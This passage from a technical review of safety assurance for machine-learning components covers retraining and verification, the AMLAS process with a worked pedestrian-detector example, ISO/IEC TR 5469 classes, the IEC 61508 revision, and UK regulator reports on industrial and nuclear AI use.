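This problem also affects the safety of language models. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. Fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the new examples are harmless. If the examples include no dangerous requests, the new training does not penalise the model for ceasing to refuse them. Mixing in examples of refusals helps, but only with the kinds of request they represent, and the developer has to repeat the safety tests on the new version.

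For small networks, a verifier offers stronger protection. A developer could rerun all the proofs on a retrained collision-avoidance network before release, much as SCANN checked each change. At 116 seconds per question, the competition's 186 proofs and counterexamples would take at most six hours. In 2017, the first property alone took more than four and a half days of computing.

Six hours is acceptable between releases but not between learning steps in flight. An alternative is to prove the property once for a whole range of weights, as the York lifecycle did for the heater. NNV, one of the programs in the 2026 competition, can now analyse changes in weights as well as inputs. The two-unit valve controller shows what such a proof provides. If learning can change each output weight by a fraction d, the smallest opening between 80 and 100 °C occurs at 100 °C and is

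2(1 − d) − (1 + d) = 1 − 3d

The opening therefore stays at or above 0.8 as long as neither weight moves by more than about 6.7%. Within those limits the controller can learn without further proofs. If millions of weights could each move, the calculated range of outputs would soon become too wide to be useful.

Most deployed networks avoid the problem by not learning in service. The weights of a commercial language model normally stay fixed while people use it, and its developer changes them by releasing a new version. Kurd and Kelly described this restriction as safe but limiting. It limits a language model less than it limited their controllers, because a language model can adapt to instructions and examples in its input without changing its weights.

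That ability also weakens the assurance that frozen weights provide. The York criterion G3 required repeatable outputs, not fixed weights. An assistant that saves notes between conversations may answer the same request differently next month, even if its weights haven't changed, because the notes have become part of its input, so an assessor who tested the request without the notes would have tested a different input.

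## Lifecycles for machine learning in standards since 2019

A developer who updates a network regularly needs rules for how much of the safety work to repeat each time. In January 2019 a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club covered such updates in its objectives for autonomous systems. The same guidance document reproduced the 1996 list of requirements for a neural network standard, and it shows what safety engineers thought of that list 23 years later.

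### The 1996 list as a check

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) groups its objectives under six headings. "Adaptation" covers changes after a network enters service, "experience" covers the data, and "task" covers the performance the network must reach. The other three headings are algorithm, software and hardware.

The group then compared its objectives with two outside sources, a 2018 analysis of gaps in the car industry's safety standard and the 1996 list by Bedford, Morgan and Austin. It valued the list because its age made it independent of recent trends. Twelve of the list's 18 requirements matched at least one objective. The other six concerned staff knowledge, the network's connections to other components, or the hazards of the whole system. The group placed these outside the document's scope but rejected none as obsolete.

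The matches show that the two groups agreed, but they are weak evidence that the 1996 list shaped the objectives. Alexander and colleagues called the matches approximate and wrote that they were not a key part of deriving the objectives.

None of the 1996 requirements matched an objective on adaptation, and the group put this down to the list's age. That is only partly convincing, because the Lloyd's Register project deliberately left out networks that keep learning after installation, so engineers of the time knew of the problem and postponed it. They had less reason to think about a fleet of cars that receives a new network every night. One question in the 2019 document is whether all the cars should run the same version. Cars running the same version share all its faults, but allowing different versions means someone has to assess each one.

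The 2019 objectives were a draft that nobody had used in practice, and they did not distinguish between more and less critical systems. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) revised them after trying them on several projects, and added an example of how to vary the effort between two levels of criticality. One revised objective reads "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated", which is close to York's criterion G4. The club still did not consider the objectives "proven through use".

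### AMLAS and a pedestrian detector

The club's objectives describe what a developer should demonstrate, but not the order in which to work. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York supplied a process in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), along with reusable safety case patterns in Kelly's Goal Structuring Notation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and reports that a developer has to produce 34 items of evidence.

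According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the method covers offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before installation, and its six stages run in parallel with development. For a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, the stages would be roughly as follows.

1. Safety assurance scoping. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole car, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and decide which safety requirements the network has to help meet.
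2. Safety requirements. They turn these into measurable requirements for the network.
3. Data management. They specify what the images must contain, collect them, and reserve some for verification.
4. Model learning. The developers train networks, test them and record their choices.
5. Model verification. Using the reserved images, which the developers have not seen, the engineers check the chosen network against its requirements. They may also use a verification program.
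6. Model deployment. They install the network, test it in the car, and monitor it for inputs and outputs that break the assumptions of the safety case.

The second stage lets the developer do without a complete specification. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and can slow down by 7 metres per second every second. Its braking distance is

13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 m

If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 6.9 m, so the system has to decide whether to brake while the pedestrian is still about 21 m away. To avoid braking for a single false detection, it waits until the network has found the pedestrian in at least three of five successive images. Collecting five images takes another half second, in which the car travels another 6.9 m. The network therefore has to start detecting the pedestrian at about 28 m.

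If the hazard analysis sets the tolerable rate of missed pedestrians at 1% of encounters, the performance requirement might read: "Between 28 and 21 metres, the network shall detect a pedestrian in the car's path in at least three of five successive images, in 99% of encounters." A robustness requirement would add that the network must achieve this rate at night, in rain, and when a parked car partly hides the pedestrian.

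The developer can then work out how good the network must be on single images. If it misses a pedestrian in a fraction m of images, independently each time, it fails in an encounter with probability

P = 10m³(1 − m)² + 5m⁴(1 − m) + m⁵

For m = 0.1 this is 0.0086, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one image in ten would just meet the requirement. But successive images are nearly identical, and a dark coat that hides someone in one image will probably hide them in the next. If the network either detects or misses a pedestrian for the whole sequence, it fails in 10% of encounters. The verification data must therefore consist of sequences, with each encounter counted once.

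The engineers derived the distances in this requirement from the car's brakes and the 99% from the hazard analysis, but they left the labelled images to define what a pedestrian looks like. This moves the vagueness into the labels. If the people who label the images disagree about whether someone on a scooter is a pedestrian, the network will learn a mixture of their opinions, and the test score won't show which answer is safe.

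AMLAS also replaces the safe mapping called for in the York researchers' criterion G2 with a failure rate under stated conditions, because nobody can list the safe outputs for every camera image. A network can meet this requirement and still miss a particular kind of pedestrian every time, unless someone has made that kind a separate condition.

### Three lifecycles compared

The table compares the AMLAS stages with the six Aston stages and the stages of York's W-shaped lifecycle. "Kept" means only that the later method includes similar work.

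| Task | Aston | York, W-shaped | AMLAS | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Problem definition | Determination of requirements | Safety assurance scoping | Kept, but AMLAS starts from the hazards of the whole system |
| Set safety requirements | No separate stage | Hazard analysis of the sub-initial knowledge | Safety requirements | Kept, as measured performance and robustness instead of rules |
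| Prepare data | Data collection; preliminary data analysis | No separate stage | Data management | Kept |
| Insert experts' rules | None, though developers record prior knowledge | Initial knowledge | None | Dropped |
| Train | Model development | Dynamic learning | Model learning | Kept |
| Examine the result | Checks without a stage of their own | Refined symbolic knowledge; knowledge extraction | Model verification | Readable rules dropped; a separate stage with reserved data is new |
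| Put into service | Integration; operation and maintenance | No separate stage | Model deployment | Kept |
| Learn in service | None; developers retrain the network | Static learning | None | Dropped |

The largest loss from the earlier York lifecycle is the readable rules inside the network, which engineers were meant to search for new hazards. In AMLAS, engineers look for hazards mainly in the system around the network, then test whether the network meets the safety requirements assigned to it. This suits a pedestrian detector, because no expert could have written its rules. For a controller with one or two inputs, it leaves out a useful check, although a developer could still include an analysis of the weights as verification evidence.

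### Classes of technology in TR 5469

The revision of IEC 61508 started from a different question, which was whether the standard allowed artificial intelligence at all. Audrey Canning, who led the group that maintains the standard's software part, described the group's discussions in the Institution of Engineering and Technology's webinar *Functional Safety and AI* (2020). In July 2019 the group agreed that it should at least clarify whether the standard banned artificial intelligence, and prepare guidance if it did not.

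The result was the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. A technical report gives information and sets no binding requirements. According to the report, mature safety standards do not cover artificial intelligence, and some explicitly forbid it. It gives an example of how to classify a use of the technology by its role and by how well developers can justify it.

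| Usage level | Role of the artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make decisions, as in some diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development; the resulting function can make decisions automatically (B1) or cannot (B2) |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly, for instance by making an emergency shutdown act more often |
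| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it |

The second part of the classification has three classes. In Class I, developers can build and review the technology using existing safety standards. In Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. In Class III, no suitable methods are known, and the report gives no way to justify using the technology at levels A1 to C. At level D, the usual principles apply to any class.

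A network's class depends on how well people can analyse it. The report allows Class I for a model whose parameters engineers set by hand, or whose learned parameters they can analyse and verify after training. The two-unit valve controller could qualify, and Canning's slides put a sufficiently simple deep network in Class I. The same slides give automatic braking with pedestrian recognition as an example of level A1 and list multi-layer deep learning under the class without suitable methods. A developer of the pedestrian detector would have to argue that methods such as AMLAS have since moved it into Class II.

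The report accepts that development may begin with vague goals, but warns that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety. It suggests that developers write an extremely detailed specification, cover the whole environment with training data, or combine the two. Neither can be complete for a city street, so the developer must rely on the statistical argument and its assumptions about which situations will occur.

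The measures it recommends would be familiar to researchers from the 1990s. It has sections on detecting when to switch away from the network, supervising the network within safe limits, and using redundancy and diversity. These correspond to novelty monitors, safety bags and groups of diverse networks.

The report is stricter than the York researchers about learning in service. The example classification allows it only at level D, where the network cannot affect safety, and this excludes the roles SCANN was meant for. Canning had described a possible exception if other means kept the learned behaviour within safe bounds, and SCANN's constraints were an attempt to do that. Since the report is not binding, a developer could still argue for this exception.

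ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements the industry's standards for malfunctions and for systems that work as designed but not well enough. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the artificial intelligence from those of the vehicle, manage each data set through its own lifecycle, verify the trained model, and monitor it after release. These steps resemble those of AMLAS.

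### The third edition of IEC 61508

The draft scope of Part 1 of the third edition adopts the classes. The standard would apply to Class I on its own, and to Class II together with the extra requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Safety integrity levels could apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class. The draft scope of Part 3, on software, is harder to interpret because it lists Classes II and III after Class I without giving the conditions for covering them. IEC counts the clarification about artificial intelligence among the edition's significant technical changes.

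Neither the standard nor the specification seems to be finished. Voting on the draft of Part 3 ran from 21 February to 16 May 2025. Part 2 reached the final-text stage on 29 May 2026, and Albania's standards body listed the next step for 21 August. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition.

DIN, the German standards institute, says Part 1 of TS 22440 sets requirements for using artificial intelligence within safety functions, for protecting systems that use it, and for using it to develop safety functions. Part 3 will contain examples, and ISO/IEC accepted comments on the committee draft of that part until 11 April 2026. A developer with a Class II network will need this specification as well as the new edition of IEC 61508.

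The old limit by SIL therefore still formally applies, because the second edition, published in 2010, contains the row on fault correction and remains in force until the third replaces it. The draft scopes do not link the classes to SILs, which suggests a move away from a single limit for all artificial intelligence. But the draft of Part 3 keeps its annex of recommended techniques, and it is unclear from the scopes whether the old row is still there. If it is, a developer could face two tests for the same network, one based on its class and one on a row written with expert systems in mind.

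IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) explains that British enforcing authorities normally look for conformity with standards and recognised codes, but that developers can argue from first principles where none exist. It also states that there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with artificial intelligence, so such an argument would have little precedent.

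### What industry reported to HSE

Companies have started using AI without waiting for the standards. In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 examples of AI use from 14 sectors. Of these, 150 came from an anonymous online survey that ran between August and November 2024 and was advertised mainly on LinkedIn. HSE staff supplied the rest. A language-processing program sorted the examples by purpose, and it was right for 84% of a sample of 100.

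| Purpose | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% |
| Monitoring of workers and workplaces | 16.2% |
| Maintenance | 3.6% |
| Other | 33.2% |

Lisboa's 2001 review found neural networks only in advisory roles. The new examples include self-driving quarry vehicles, a system that stops the lift on a refuse lorry when a worker is in danger, and software that sets the fill limits of process vessels. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not describe British industry as a whole, but the examples suggest that some companies now let artificial intelligence act without waiting for a person.

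In a finer classification, the most common single use was writing safety documents, such as risk assessments, accounting for 25.1% of the examples. This use puts a network at the start of the safety lifecycle. If a language model leaves a hazard out of the risk assessment and the reviewer doesn't notice, nobody will write a requirement to control it, and later tests against the requirements will not reveal the omission.

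Respondents most often reported problems with the quality and availability of data. They also mentioned a shortage of skilled people and difficulty connecting the new systems to old ones. The risks they listed included workers relying on the system too much, losing their own expertise, or ignoring warnings because there are so many. For computer vision, 23.5% did not know what type of artificial intelligence they were using. An owner who doesn't know that a camera system contains a trained network is unlikely to ask whether the training images resembled the site. Asking that kind of question exposed the sleep monitor's weakness.

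Many respondents relied on a person to approve safety-critical outputs. Chambers and colleagues thought this prudent, but wrote that more critical and autonomous systems would need assurance beyond simple human oversight.

### The nuclear regulator's characterisation

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees British nuclear sites, commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to describe the difficulties of justifying artificial intelligence. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard argues, like the York researchers, that developers who could write a complete specification, giving the correct behaviour for every input, would probably not need a network. Developers can usually give only a general requirement, such as identifying people in an image, and the training data become the detailed specification. Nabney and colleagues reached much the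 same view of data in the 1990s.

This makes both halves of a British nuclear safety justification harder to establish. The first half, production excellence, shows that the developers followed good practice at every step. Machine learning has little settled practice, and following it would not remove faults as reliably as in conventional software, because nobody can trace a requirement through to the weights. The second half consists of independent checks on the finished system, which for a complex model are often limited to black-box tests.

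Adelard thinks testing alone is very unlikely to give the necessary confidence, because the output can change unexpectedly between tested inputs. This objection is weaker when the claim is about how often the network fails, and Adelard recommends treating a network's failures as random in practice. The 3/n rule then applies, but the tests would have to represent rare plant conditions, for which there may be almost no data.

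Its main recommendation is to analyse the whole system before the network, and to use networks where the system can tolerate their mistakes. For example, a conventional monitor might limit the network's outputs, or an operator might intervene. Adelard warns against adding an operator merely to take the blame for mistakes they have little chance of correcting.

Adelard generally assumes that a network stops learning before installation. To justify a network that keeps learning, a developer would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases. Many of the nuclear applications now under discussion are in design and maintenance, where people may be able to check a network's output before anyone acts on it.
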